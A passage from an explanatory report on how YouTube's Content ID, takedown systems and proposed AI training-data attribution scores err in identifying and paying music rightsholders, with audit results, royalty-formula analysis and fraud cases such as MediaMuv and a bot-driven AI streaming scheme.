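| Appeals after a lost dispute | 84,665 |
| Appeals that skipped the dispute stage | 94,343 |
| Appeals that uploaders lost | 81,833 |
| Lost appeals that ended in removal | 13,486 |
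| Counter-notifications after those removals | 2,996 |

About 94% of the uploaders who lost a dispute did not appeal, although 54% of all appeals succeeded. Some who gave up had probably realised that the claim was right. Others may have had a good case but decided that one video was not worth risking a strike, as EFF's interviewees described.

Many uploaders also have little reason to dispute a claim, even one they know is wrong, because copyright owners usually leave the video up and run advertisements on it. A parent who posts a school recital and has never earned money from YouTube, for example, loses no income.

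The figures therefore do not give a useful upper limit on the number of wrong claims. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025, equal to 0.35% of all claims. If 5% of claims were wrong, those successful disputes would have corrected only about one wrong claim in 14. A successful dispute also does not prove the claim was wrong, because the claimant may not have replied. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a study by Berkowitz of 29 claims, in which the rightsholders released eight and let the other 21 expire.

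Dispute rates are still somewhat useful for comparing types of claim. Some copyright owners can manually claim videos that YouTube's software missed. Uploaders disputed 0.97% of these manual claims in late 2023, compared with 0.42% of automatic ones. YouTube presents the lower rate for automatic claims as a sign of how well it has tuned the software. That may be true, but people make manual claims only where the software found no match, and those are likely to be the harder cases.

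YouTube also has little financial reason to look for wrong claims, because it keeps a share of the advertising money on claimed videos whether or not the rest goes to the right owner. *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* (Grosse Ruse-Khan, 2020) puts that share at around 40 to 50%.

### Errors in takedown notices

Takedown notices, which anyone can send YouTube through a public web form, attract more false claims. In late 2023 YouTube's reviewers judged that 6.2% of the videos in these requests were the target of a likely false claim of ownership. They found the requests invalid for another 6.5% for other reasons, such as the sender complaining about a trademark instead of a copyright. YouTube removed 86% of the videos requested through the form, compared with 98.6% of those requested through a restricted tool for businesses that send many notices.

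Uploaders contested 9.9% of web form removals in 2025, nearly 20 times the rate for Content ID claims. More abuse of the web form could explain the difference, but so could the consequences of a removal. It takes the video offline and brings a strike that can threaten the channel, so uploaders may contest it even if they would ignore a claim that only places ads on the video.

YouTube forwarded about a fifth of the counter-notifications from late 2023 to the people who had requested the removals. It rejected most of the rest because they lacked a legally required detail or did not explain the uploader's right to use the material. YouTube gives the example of an uploader who wrote only that he had credited the owner. These rejections don't show that the videos were infringing, because YouTube says it cannot decide questions of ownership. TorrentFreak reports that uploaders took disputes over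 10,698 Content ID claims to the last stage in 2025, and fewer than 1% of those claims led to a lawsuit.

Samantha Shokin, a musician, challenged a removal and lost. In October 2026 a company called Media Nov Records used an automated takedown tool to claim that it owned a recording she had made five years earlier of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk tune from the 1800s that is in the public domain. YouTube removed the video, gave her channel a strike and rejected both her appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter at 404 Media. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to count every rejected appeal as a correct claim.

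Google Search handles takedowns on a much larger scale, with software on both sides. Rightsholders asked it to remove more than five billion web addresses in 2025. Fifteen years earlier it had received 250,000 notices in a year. One company, Link-Busters, which works for major book publishers, sent more than 3.2 billion of the addresses. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* breaks down what Google did with them:

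| Outcome | Share of reported addresses |
|---|---|
| Google removed the address from its results | about 54% |
| The address was not in Google's index | about 35% |
| Somebody had already reported the address | 8% |
| Google took no action | about 3% |

The last row, about 150 million addresses, comes closest to an error rate. It includes requests to remove Wikipedia entries, New York Times articles and government websites. TorrentFreak says Google is good at catching such mistakes when the site is well known, so the 3% probably leaves out errors that affect obscure sites. A removal also doesn't show that the notice was right, since Google most likely approves requests by algorithm unless something looks wrong.

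A copyright notice can affect a page that isn't in Google's search index, because Google blocks such pages in advance. A mistaken notice could therefore keep a lawful page from appearing in search results. Van der Sar reports in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* that senders listed 5.25 billion addresses between January and 28 November 2026, and that the share outside the index rose from about a quarter in May to 54% in November. Google's public page on these requests has not changed since early May, so Van der Sar took the later numbers from a raw data file that Google still updates.

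Researchers had concerns about the notice system well before it reached this size. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, a 2016 empirical study of the US system by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, found many notices of doubtful validity.

### Uploading songs with known owners

Complaints and rejections reveal only the errors that somebody caught. To find the rest, researchers have to upload works whose legal status they already know and see what the software does. Arnórsson and colleagues did this with thousands of videos. Their results come from a preliminary draft dated July 2026 and may change. Three members of the team outlined the project earlier in a conference abstract (Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*).

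The team put music behind a blank screen and uploaded the videos as private, so nobody else could watch them but Content ID would still scan them. They recorded who claimed each video, whether the claim concerned the recording or the composition, and in which countries it applied. They also confirmed that YouTube had finished checking every video, so they would not mistake an unscanned upload for one that Content ID had cleared.

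They used three collections of music:

- 4,000 commercial recordings in copyright, as 30-second previews from Spotify. The sample covered all genres and levels of popularity, and a perfect system would have claimed every one.
- 790 recordings of classical works that are out of copyright, such as museum concerts, released under Creative Commons licences. YouTube's own rules exclude such recordings from Content ID, so a perfect system would have claimed none.
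- 630 works by 22 composers of the early 20th century. All are still in copyright in the European Union, but only some are in the United States.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims on commercial recordings that named the right work | 2,141 of 2,186 (97.9%) |
| Commercial recordings that Content ID claimed | 2,186 of 4,000 (54.65%) |
| Freely usable classical recordings that it claimed | 359 of 790 (45.4%) |
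| Claims on the classical recordings that named the right composition | 386 of 417 (92.6%) |

When Content ID claimed a commercial recording, it almost always named the right song. The researchers checked this by comparing titles and artists, because YouTube doesn't reveal the reference file behind a claim. Simple text matching settled 1,989 cases. The researchers used a language model with web search to check the remaining 197, and it rejected 45. Some of those 45 may be correct matches to badly labelled reference files.

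Yet Content ID missed 45% of the recordings it could have claimed. The researchers wanted to know how much of this was the software's fault, so they calculated a claim rate that allows for works the software cannot detect:

adjusted claim rate = (share of claims naming the right work × share of uploads claimed) ÷ α

Here α is the probability that the software can detect a work when it has a usable reference file. The team could not measure α for Content ID, so they used a range from a 2007 study in which Google engineers tested similar technology. The range runs from 0.90 for degraded ten-second clips to 0.997 for full tracks. The rate is 0.979 × 0.5465 ÷ α, which is about 59.5% when α is 0.90 and 53.7% when it is 0.997. Even with the lower α, about 40% of protected recordings went unclaimed for some reason other than the software failing to detect them.

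A missing claim isn't always a matching failure. The owner may have decided that Content ID was not worth the trouble, or may never have heard of it, and the researchers could see only that no claim appeared. They also tested clips without the talking and background noise of ordinary videos, and did not test fair use.

### Claims on music that anyone may use

The 45.4% rate is the share of uploads of freely usable recordings that drew a claim. The share of all claims that are wrong may be different, because it depends on how often people upload such music.

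Suppose that, of every 1,000 videos with music, 950 use commercial recordings and 50 use recordings that nobody should claim. At the rates in the audit, Content ID would make about 519 justified claims and 23 unjustified ones, so about 4% of its claims would be wrong. At that rate, 2.5 billion claims a year would include about 100 million wrong ones, roughly eight times the number that uploaders dispute. The 50 in 1,000 is only an assumption, and classical music may be an unusually hard test because so many performers record the same pieces. But the example shows how uploaders could dispute only 0.51% of claims even if many more were wrong.

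The classical results also complicate the draft's conclusion that the matching is accurate. Content ID usually identified the composition correctly, but it matched every performance to the wrong recording. A 1960s performance of a Bach suite might be identified as a different artist's recording from 2010. Of the 417 claims, 295 came from the part of the system that looks for a particular recording. Identifying the composition correctly doesn't help the piano teacher, whose only copyright is in her performance. Some of these errors may come from mislabelled reference files, but the researchers could not tell how many.

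The rest of the problem is in the records that owners supply. A claim on a composition lists a title and writers, which someone enters separately from the reference recording. In 78 of the 122 composition claims on the classical recordings, those details described a different work from the one named in the claim's heading. Some credited Béla Bartók, who died in 1945, with a piece that Joseph Haydn wrote more than 200 years ago. The draft links some of the false information to one claimant that appears to assert rights it doesn't hold.

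This matters for payment by measured influence because an attribution score identifies a work but not its owner. A developer could correctly calculate that a Haydn quartet influenced a piece of generated music and still pay whoever had registered the quartet as Bartók's.

### Copyright that ends at a border

Content ID lets owners claim a work in some countries and not others, so it could follow the different copyright terms described earlier. The third collection tested whether it does. All of Dmitri Shostakovich's works remain in copyright in the European Union until 2045. In the United States, his first symphony, published in 1927, is out of copyright, but his fifth, published in 1939, is not. A correct claim on the first symphony would therefore apply in the European Union but not in the United States.

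The researchers needed claims on the composition, but Content ID looks for a matching recording first. When it found one, they filtered out the high frequencies, shifted the pitch and uploaded the music again, up to six times, until the recording match disappeared. They were deliberately copying how some uploaders disguise music to avoid claims.

Of the 641 claims on works that were out of copyright in the United States, 315 (49%) still applied there, compared with 654 of the 1,055 claims (62%) on works still protected there. This was partly because owners treat different composers differently. Among works by the same composer, the gap shrank to between six and nine percentage points. An owner's decision to claim a work in the United States therefore had little to do with whether it was still in copyright there. The 49% covers only works that somebody had claimed somewhere, so it can't be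 applied to every old composition on YouTube.

In most of these cases the software had recognised the right work. Owners seem to choose the countries where they claim rights for a composer or a whole catalogue at once. The researchers show that checking each work's copyright would not be very expensive. They determined each work's American copyright status in three ways. One method had OpenAI's GPT-5 search the web and apply the legal rules. It cost less than $0.50 per composition, and its results agreed closely with those of the other two methods, which used publication dates and the notes in a large online library of scores. YouTube could run such a check when an owner registers a work. The check would catch expired copyrights, but it would not settle who owns an unexpired one.

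### Whose music gets protected

Content ID also protects the three major labels (Universal, Sony and Warner) much better than independent labels. In the audit, about 94% of the major labels' recordings were claimed, compared with about 57% of those of independent labels, after adjusting for the country where each recording was registered. Without that adjustment, the rates were about 90% and 51%.

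The chance of a claim was 67 percentage points higher for the most popular independent recordings on Spotify's scale than for the least popular, compared with a 25-point difference for major-label recordings. The majors appear to register nearly everything they own, while independent music is mostly covered once it becomes popular.

YouTube decides who can use Content ID directly. It says it had over 9,000 Content ID partners in late 2022. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* put the number with access at 7,703, and by 2025 it was 7,626. Of these, 4,454 used the system, and they were responsible for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube. YouTube says it regularly reviews whether partners still need the tool.

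Hundreds of thousands of other owners use the web form or the Copyright Match Tool, which looks for full copies of a creator's own videos. Both can get a video removed, but neither lets the owner collect its advertising money. An owner who would leave a fan video up in return for the revenue therefore needs Content ID. Applicants must show that they need it, and YouTube judges this mainly by their history of valid takedown requests, which favours companies that already have staff to send them.

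The intermediaries that everyone else relies on are usually the distributors that deliver their music to streaming services. Arnórsson and colleagues list the terms that four of them offered in mid-2026:

| Distributor | Charge for Content ID | Share of Content ID revenue it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| DistroKid | $4.95 per single or $14.95 per album, every year | 20% |
| TuneCore | No separate fee | 20% |
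| CD Baby | No separate fee | 30% |
| LANDR | Subscription of $23.99 to $44.99 a year | 20% |

A songwriter who registers ten singles for Content ID through DistroKid would pay $49.50 a year. To break even, she would need about $62 a year in Content ID revenue after YouTube's cut. Many obscure songs won't earn enough to cover the fee, so leaving them unregistered can be sensible. The low claim rate for independent music is therefore partly a result of price, not only of exclusion. Some owners do want access and can't get it. One commenter told the US Copyright Office that under YouTube's policy "the little guy need not apply".

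The major record companies often own the intermediaries. Sony owns The Orchard, and Universal bought CD Baby's parent company in February 2026. In the audit, the three majors had released about 8% of the commercial recordings but were named in 36% of the claims, probably because smaller labels rely on them for distribution.

YouTube defends restricting access to Content ID as protection against abuse. Attempted abuse of the open web form is more than ten times as common as abuse of its other removal tools. A false notice on the form affects one video or a handful, whereas a single bad reference file in Content ID can affect thousands. The audit's classical results support this argument, because wider access would give more people the chance to register music they don't own. But those results also show that vetting applicants isn't enough, since every wrong claim in the test came through an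 account that YouTube had approved.

Arnórsson and colleagues add a simple economic model in which a profit-seeking platform limits access and spends too little on checking its data. They suggest several remedies, including published access criteria with a right of appeal and rules on intermediaries' fees. Their most practical suggestion is to separate detection from enforcement. A songwriter with ten songs could then submit reference files and see which videos use her music, but would have to prove ownership before blocking a video or taking its advertising money.

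## How well influence on AI output can be measured

The direct way to test an attribution score is to retrain the model without the work, since nobody can check the score by listening. The scores exist to avoid that expense, so researchers test them on small models, where they can afford some retraining.

### Testing scores by retraining

Deng and colleagues tested TRAK and LoGra, the two methods they tried for Generative Content ID, in four steps.

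1. They picked random groups of training pieces.
2. For each group, they retrained the model without those pieces and measured how much less likely it became to produce a given generated piece.
3. They added up the attribution scores of the pieces in the group.
4. They compared the two results across all the groups with a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the groups in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

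*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a common test of the same kind, the linear datamodeling score.

On the pop model, the correlation was 0.410 for LoGra and 0.366 for TRAK. On classical piano music, it was 0.354 and 0.301. Random scores had correlations near zero, so both methods clearly detect a real signal. Three programs that measure how alike two pieces sound had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.068.

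A correlation of 0.41 still leaves a lot of room for error. If both sets of numbers are roughly bell-shaped, the scores would pick the more influential of two groups about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The test also covers groups, while royalties go to individual owners. Errors in the scores of single pieces partly cancel when the scores are added up, so a group's total can be about right even if our ballad's score is far off.

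### Ranking creators and setting their pay

Zhang and colleagues ran a test closer to what a royalty system would have to do. They further trained Stable Audio Open, a publicly available audio generator, on the catalogues of 22 artists, 475 Creative Commons tracks in all. They then repeated that training 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. For 200 generated clips, they measured how much the model's error rose when it had not trained on a given artist, and treated the increase as that artist's true contribution to the clip. The contribution was positive for 97.6% of the 4,400 pairs of artist and clip, as one would expect if training on an artist's music helps.

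These contributions were compared with scores from EKFAC, an influence function that uses a compact approximation of the Hessian, and D-TRAK, which adapts TRAK to models that generate by removing noise.

| Result for the 22 artists | EKFAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with true contributions | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Average ordinary correlation, which also reflects size | 0.188 | 0.177 |
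| Change in score per unit of true contribution (median size) | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Artists whose scores moved the wrong way | 6 | 3 |

Under the same assumption, a rank correlation of 0.05 means that, of two artists, the one with the higher score would have contributed more to a clip about 52% of the time.

The third row matters for pay because the two methods rank artists with equal accuracy, but their scores differ in size by a factor of about 1,500. Suppose a contract multiplies the score by the company's revenue, and an artist's D-TRAK score earns her $10. If the company switched to EKFAC and changed nothing else, the same contribution would earn her about $15,000.

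If the scores were on the wrong scale, a company would notice and rescale them. But finding the right scale requires knowing the true contributions, and measuring those takes the retraining the company wanted to avoid. The scale also differs between artists, so one conversion factor would not correct everyone's pay. If owners split a fixed pool in proportion to their scores, any factor common to all of them cancels out. Splitting the pool by rank ignores the size of the scores, but pay then depends entirely on rankings that are barely better than chance.

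The artists in the last row have a worse problem, because their scores tended to be lower for clips to which they had contributed more. One of the six artists in that row under EKFAC was a classical musician with 31 tracks, whose catalogue was the most consistent in genre of all 22. Under D-TRAK, Zhang and colleagues found that only this musician's catalogue was measured well enough to justify paying mainly by royalty, and only if the musician didn't mind risk much.

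Zhang and colleagues got similar results in a pilot test on written musical notes, using 100 artists' catalogues, 500 generated outputs per model, and the LoGra and TRAK methods. LoGra did clearly better than TRAK, but correlations with the true contributions were about as weak as for audio. The two methods' scores also differed in scale by a factor of around ten trillion.

This looks inconsistent with the 0.41 that Deng and colleagues found for LoGra with the same type of model and the same source of pop songs, but the two teams asked different questions. Deng and colleagues predicted the effect of removing random groups of training data, which probably held much more music than one artist's catalogue. Removing more music changes the model more, so chance differences between training runs matter less. A royalty system has to determine which artist contributed more to a particular track,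 which is harder.

### From noisy scores to fixed fees

Zhang and colleagues turn these measurements into a royalty rate. They start from a quantity they call informativeness, which describes how well an artist's scores track her true contributions:

I = Cov(a, t) / Var(a)

Here a is the attribution score and t is the true contribution. Cov(a, t) measures how much the two vary together, and Var(a) measures how much the score varies. If I is 0.1, a score that is one unit higher goes with a true contribution that is 0.1 units higher on average. If the scores are on the right scale and contain only random error, I lies between 0, for scores that carry no information, and 1, for perfect scores. A value outside that range means the scale is wrong, or the sign is, as it was for the six artists under EKFAC and the three under D-TRAK.

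In their contract the royalty is r × a × R, where R is the company's revenue. The researchers choose the royalty rate r that maximises

r × Cov(aR, tR) − (α/2) × r² × Var(aR)

The first term rewards a royalty that rises and falls with the artist's true contribution to revenue. The second is a penalty for making her income uncertain, and α is her risk aversion, a number for how strongly she prefers steady pay. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

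Cov(aR, tR) − α × r × Var(aR) = 0, so r = Cov(aR, tR) / (α × Var(aR))

The researchers assume that revenue is independent of the scores and contributions, and measure both as deviations from their averages. Revenue then multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount and cancels out, which leaves

r = I / α, limited to between 0 and 1

The lower limit means an artist with a negative I gets no royalty instead of owing the company money. The upper limit means the company never pays an artist more than the revenue it attributes to her.

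Suppose an artist's informativeness is 0.1 and her risk aversion is 2. Her royalty rate is 0.1 / 2, or 5% of the revenue the company attributes to her catalogue. She would license her music for $1,000 a month, and the company expects to attribute $2,000 of monthly revenue to her. The royalty averages $100 a month, so the fixed fee has to be about $900, plus a little extra for the uncertainty. If the scores were perfect, the rate would be 50% and the royalty alone would average $1,000.

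Under the same rule, a less risk-averse owner gets a higher rate. With equally noisy scores, a large label with a risk aversion of 0.5 would get 20%.

Most of the 22 artists were worse off than this example. For the typical one, random error in the scores varied about 20 times as much as the true contributions, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05. The formula I = S / (1 + S), where S is that ratio, gives an informativeness of just under 0.05 and a royalty rate of about 2.4% at a risk aversion of 2. At that risk aversion, none of the 22 had scores precise enough to be paid mainly by royalty under the paper's recommendations. By the paper's estimate, the ratio would have to be 25 to 40 times higher to close half the gap between today's scores and perfect ones.

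The result depends on how risk-averse musicians are, which the researchers did not measure, so they tried several values. The formula also assumes that someone wants pay to follow contribution. The contributions that the researchers treated as true may be noisy, because they trained only one model without each artist, and two training runs on identical data can give different results. Some of the poor correlation may therefore come from that noise and not from the scores.

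Supporters of royalties could also point out that this test evaluates one clip at a time, while a month's pay would be based on thousands or millions of outputs. Adding up that many outputs would partly cancel random errors, but it would not correct a wrong sign or scale.

### Scoring whole contributors

Some of the error may come from adding up scores for single works. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such sums often understate what a group of works contributed, and their method, SurrogateSHAP, scores each contributor as a whole. They further trained an image model on 5,000 paintings by 258 Post-Impressionist artists, and checked how well different scores predicted the average aesthetic rating of the model's pictures after training on half of the artists.

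SurrogateSHAP's rank correlation with the actual results was 0.39. TRAK and an influence function had correlations slightly below zero, as did the leave-one-out scores that both approximate.

The improvement is large, but SurrogateSHAP measured what each painter added to the overall quality of the model's pictures. That could help a company divide an annual pool. It would not show which painters influenced the particular picture a customer bought.

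It is also faster than retraining. Estimating the painters' scores used 700 combinations of artists at about 11 minutes each, or roughly 127 hours in total. Retraining took about 129 minutes per combination, so the same job would have taken around 1,500 hours.

Companies may have little reason to pay for better scores. In an extension of Zhang and colleagues' model, several AI companies compete for exclusive licences. The company with the most precise scores wins the catalogue, so a company with less precise scores gains nothing from improving them unless it overtakes the leader.

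### Tests on language models

Language models learn from far more text than any music model does from songs, and the same fact or phrase can appear in thousands of places. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested whether influence functions find the text that taught a model something. The researchers collected all the sentences they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then trained one model with those sentences and another without them. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, those sentences were the likely source. The researchers then checked how many of the ten sentences that influence functions scored highest came from that set.

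The results varied a lot. Up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the grammatical pattern in "There are few cars". For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found them every time. For facts, it was at most 35% for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia.

In a closer look at the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences ranked in the top ten for influence mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to a step in the calculation that gives extra weight to very short sentences. If royalties were based on scores like these, a newspaper could earn more for a dateline than an encyclopedia would for the entry that states the fact.

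The scores for some of those sentences may be accurate, because a model can learn about Paris from text that never mentions France. The researchers conclude that high-scoring text is usually relevant, though often only indirectly, but they warn that errors could lead to "unfair compensation".

Removing the source of a fact often did not stop the model from getting it right either. The Wikipedia model correctly gave roughly 660 of the facts that its training text reasonably supported, and removing the supporting sentences made it fail on only 261 of them. As with the two ballad catalogues, royalties based on leave-one-out scores would be small for the rest.

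Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in their paper on *dattri-LLM*, a software library for calculating attribution scores. They gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, further training on 512 short passages, then replayed the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. Scores from a method that follows the model's changes through training had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects of leaving passages out, twice what Deng and colleagues found for music.

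But the test was much easier than measuring influence on a commercial model. The training consisted of only 16 updates, while commercial models train for weeks or months. Each replay also kept everything else the same, so chance differences between runs could not affect the comparison. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing data or changing its weight.

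Liu and colleagues used EKFAC to score about 5.6 passages a second for their influence on a 110-billion-parameter model, using four Nvidia H200 chips. At that speed, scoring a million passages of 512 tokens would take about 50 hours. A training set of 15 trillion tokens would take about 166 years, or 24 days with 10,000 chips. The software can record the necessary data during training and reuse it for later outputs, which would spread that computation over many outputs. Computing power is therefore a much smaller obstacle for a model trained on a licensed music catalogue than for one trained on the web.

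Checking that influence scores are right takes far more computation than calculating them. Liu and colleagues measured speed on models of up to 110 billion parameters but accuracy only up to 7 billion, because testing accuracy means repeating the training. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours of processor time, including failed runs, on models that are tiny by commercial standards, and scored only a sample of about five million sentences. MAGIC, one of the most accurate methods, also takes a lot of computation when many outputs each need their own scores, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). A royalty service would face this problem because it would have to score every output it pays on.

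### What a creator could check

Suppose the owner of our ballad receives $3 and thinks she should have received $300. She would learn little about whether she was underpaid by listening to the tracks that earned her the money. Deng and colleagues asked volunteers to rate how similar pairs of generated and training pieces sounded. The ratings largely agreed with scores from similarity software, which hardly predict the effect of removing a piece from training. Her lawyer therefore could not use a resemblance to show that the influence score was wrong.

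She could ask for the calculation to be repeated. The methods in these studies are public, so somebody could rerun them if regulators secured the access to models that Deng and colleagues want. Zhang and colleagues suggest that collecting societies or other auditors do this for creators. But a repeat would show only whether the company had followed its method correctly. If a second method gave the ballad a much higher score, or one with the opposite sign, the auditor would have no obvious reason to prefer either result.

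Settling the matter would require retraining the model without the ballad, probably several times to average out chance differences. No company would do that over a $300 complaint, and even researchers rarely can. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls exact retraining intractable in most practical settings, and its own retraining check covered four generated texts. It adds that open-ended writing has no practical ground truth, because a passage can combine facts, style and structure from many sources.

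If the royalty pool is fixed, raising the ballad's score on appeal would also leave less for every other owner, and they would have no better evidence than she does. A low number of complaints would therefore be even weaker evidence of accuracy than YouTube's low dispute rate.

She would have a better chance of correcting errors outside the score itself. A good source record would show whether the ballad was in the training data, whether the company had identified the right owner and whether it had counted all her works. She could also check the arithmetic that turned the score into $3.

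Testing the scoring system would be more practical than testing each complaint. Each year, an independent auditor could retrain the model without a random sample of catalogues and publish how far the scores were off, including for small catalogues and unusual styles. Zhang and colleagues want companies to disclose how informative their scores are, so that creators can judge how much of their income to stake on them. An audit could show that the company's scores were too unreliable to justify a royalty, though it would not tell the ballad's owner what she should have earned.

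Simpler payment rules are easier to check. Water & Music lists Source Audio and Lemonaide as companies that, like LANDR, divide money by each owner's share of the dataset. If the company discloses the size of the dataset and the payment pool, an owner can check her payment by multiplying the pool by her share of the dataset.

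## How claimants and payers game the systems

Wrong Content ID claims and noisy attribution scores can arise without anyone trying to cheat. But automatic payouts also attract people who want money they haven't earned, and the company that pays has reasons to pay less.

### Claiming other people's songs

In April 2017 MediaMuv, a company owned by Webster Batista and Jose Teran, signed a contract with a firm that manages Content ID claims for music owners. MediaMuv described itself as the "writer, author, publisher, copyright holder and creator" of a huge music library and promised not to infringe anyone's rights. It owned none of the songs, according to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men for Running a $20 Million YouTube Content ID* (2021), which summarises the indictment.

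TorrentFreak's *Man Pleads Guilty to $23m YouTube Content ID Scam* describes the method Batista confessed to. The pair hired more than five people to search YouTube for Latin songs that nobody was earning money from, download them, and upload them to YouTube's rights management system as MediaMuv's own. Content ID then claimed videos that used the songs. People complained on Google's support forum as early as 2017, and one wrote that MediaMuv was making claims against users who had uploaded their own songs.

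The scheme lasted about four years. Teran admitted that he and Batista had falsely claimed more than 50,000 titles and received about $23.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023). Batista pleaded guilty in 2022, and in June 2023 a federal judge in Arizona sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison.

That is less than $470 per title on average, too little for most musicians to hire a lawyer over. Some lost much more, including one artist listed in the indictment who should have received $132,702. After the authorities asked victims to come forward, hundreds of artists did, and the lawyers on both sides agreed on $3,365,352.85 in restitution, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*. That is about 14% of what the two men took. Many of the other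 owners probably never heard about the case.

Content ID matched the songs correctly, since the reference files were copies of the real songs. But no one independently checked whether MediaMuv owned them. YouTube relied on the firm that managed the claims, and that firm relied on MediaMuv's own assurance in their contract. Because such intermediaries usually take a cut, a false claim can earn them as much as a true one.

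Raso writes in *Beyond Algorithms* that, with a few exceptions, "Anyone can apply ownership to anything" in Content ID, and that a stranger could claim the publishing rights to "Hey Jude". Raso runs Audiam, which sells rights management to publishers, so he has a reason to make unmanaged rights sound risky. But his account of how companies settle ownership conflicts, largely by contacting one another, helps explain why MediaMuv lasted so long. A false claim to "Hey Jude" would conflict with the real publisher's, and one company would contact the other. MediaMuv looked for songs that nobody was monetising, so its claims would seldom have conflicted with anyone else's.

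The songs were already on YouTube when MediaMuv claimed them. An earlier upload doesn't prove ownership, since fans often post songs before a label registers them, but it could have prompted YouTube to ask for documents. Documents would not always have been enough, because the pair behind MediaMuv sometimes forged letters in which artists appeared to grant them the rights. A reliable check would have required contacting the artist through the channel where the song first appeared.

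Compositions are easier to claim falsely than recordings, because a publisher only has to declare that it owns them. Arnórsson and colleagues found the name LatinAutorPerf on 81 of 417 claims in the classical part of their audit, where nobody had a right to claim anything. That was more than twice as many as the next claimant. Two apparently affiliated names, LatinAutor and UBEM, appeared only on claims that also named LatinAutorPerf.

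The researchers looked at how the claims were distributed because honest mistakes should be scattered among many owners, while a cluster points to a particular claimant. They found that the claims by LatinAutorPerf and its affiliates rested on wrong information about composers, including the Haydn piece credited to Bartók. They call the pattern consistent with "copyfraud", the false assertion of copyright in works that anyone may use, and cite complaints from video makers on Reddit. This is an inference from outside the company, not a court's finding, and a rights manager with badly corrupted records could produce the same cluster.

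The mislabelling would also defeat a simple check on copyright terms. Haydn died in 1809, so a program would reject the claim if the music were correctly labelled as his, but some of Bartók's works are still in copyright in the United States. YouTube could catch many such entries by comparing the title in the heading of its own claim record with the composer and title that the owner entered underneath. These often disagreed in the audit.

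### Fake listeners for fake songs

MediaMuv took money that real songs had earned, whereas Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected royalties on songs that almost nobody had chosen to hear. He ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time, according to *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026). Prosecutors cited by The Washington Times (2026) said he used AI to make hundreds of thousands of tracks because a streaming service would have noticed heavy traffic on a single song.

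He needed so many songs to keep the play count of each one plausible. If 10,000 accounts play three-minute tracks around the clock, they generate about 4.8 million plays a day. That many plays of one song by an unknown artist would look absurd. Spread over 200,000 songs, they come to 24 a day for each, about what a hobbyist with a few fans might get. Before generative AI, a fraudster would have had to find or make all those recordings some other way.

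Bots are profitable because an account can draw more from a shared royalty pool than it pays in. Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month and each play earns 0.3 cents. An account that plays three-minute songs day and night for 30 days produces 14,400 plays, worth about $43. The extra $33 comes out of what other subscribers paid.

The effect on honest owners follows from the way the pool is divided:

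payment = P × s / (S + F)

Suppose a music service divides $1 million among songs in proportion to their plays, in a month when people play songs 100 million times. A ballad with 200,000 of those plays earns its label $2,000. If bots add 5 million plays of fake songs, the same $1 million is divided across 105 million plays. The fraudster collects about $47,600, and the ballad's payment falls to about $1,905. Every other honest owner also loses 4.8% of its payment.

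Smith's lawyers argued that his scheme had little real effect on artists and songwriters, but prosecutors and music industry groups disagreed (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*). Smith took $8 million from several services between 2017 and 2024, or a little over $1 million a year. Measured against the roughly $11 billion that Spotify alone pays out in a year, an artist who earned $10,000 would have lost about a dollar. The lawyers had a point about the effect on any one artist, but the small losses added up to $8 million.

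Losses this small also go unnoticed. The musicians whom MediaMuv robbed could see its name on their videos, and some complained within months. Musicians could not detect Smith's fraud from their royalty statements. Only the streaming services had the data to catch him, and a service that shares a fixed percentage of its revenue pays out the same total whether the money goes to a singer or a fraudster. Some services did question him about his streams, and he lied to them.

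Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to give up the $8 million. On 6 October Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. Cooke calls Smith the first streaming fraudster convicted in the United States, though a Danish court had already convicted one. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, had told the judge that people commit this fraud partly because they see little legal risk. It is too early to tell whether the sentence has changed that perception.

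Deezer has published the most detailed figures on AI music and fraud. In April 2025 it estimated that it received about 20,000 AI-generated tracks a day, or 18% of uploads, according to the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO. By January 2026 the number was 60,000 a day, or 39%. Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports nearly 90,000 a day, which is more than half of all uploads on peak days.

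Few people listen to AI-generated tracks on Deezer. They account for 1 to 3% of streams, and the company says up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. The fraudulent share across its whole catalogue was 8%, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*.

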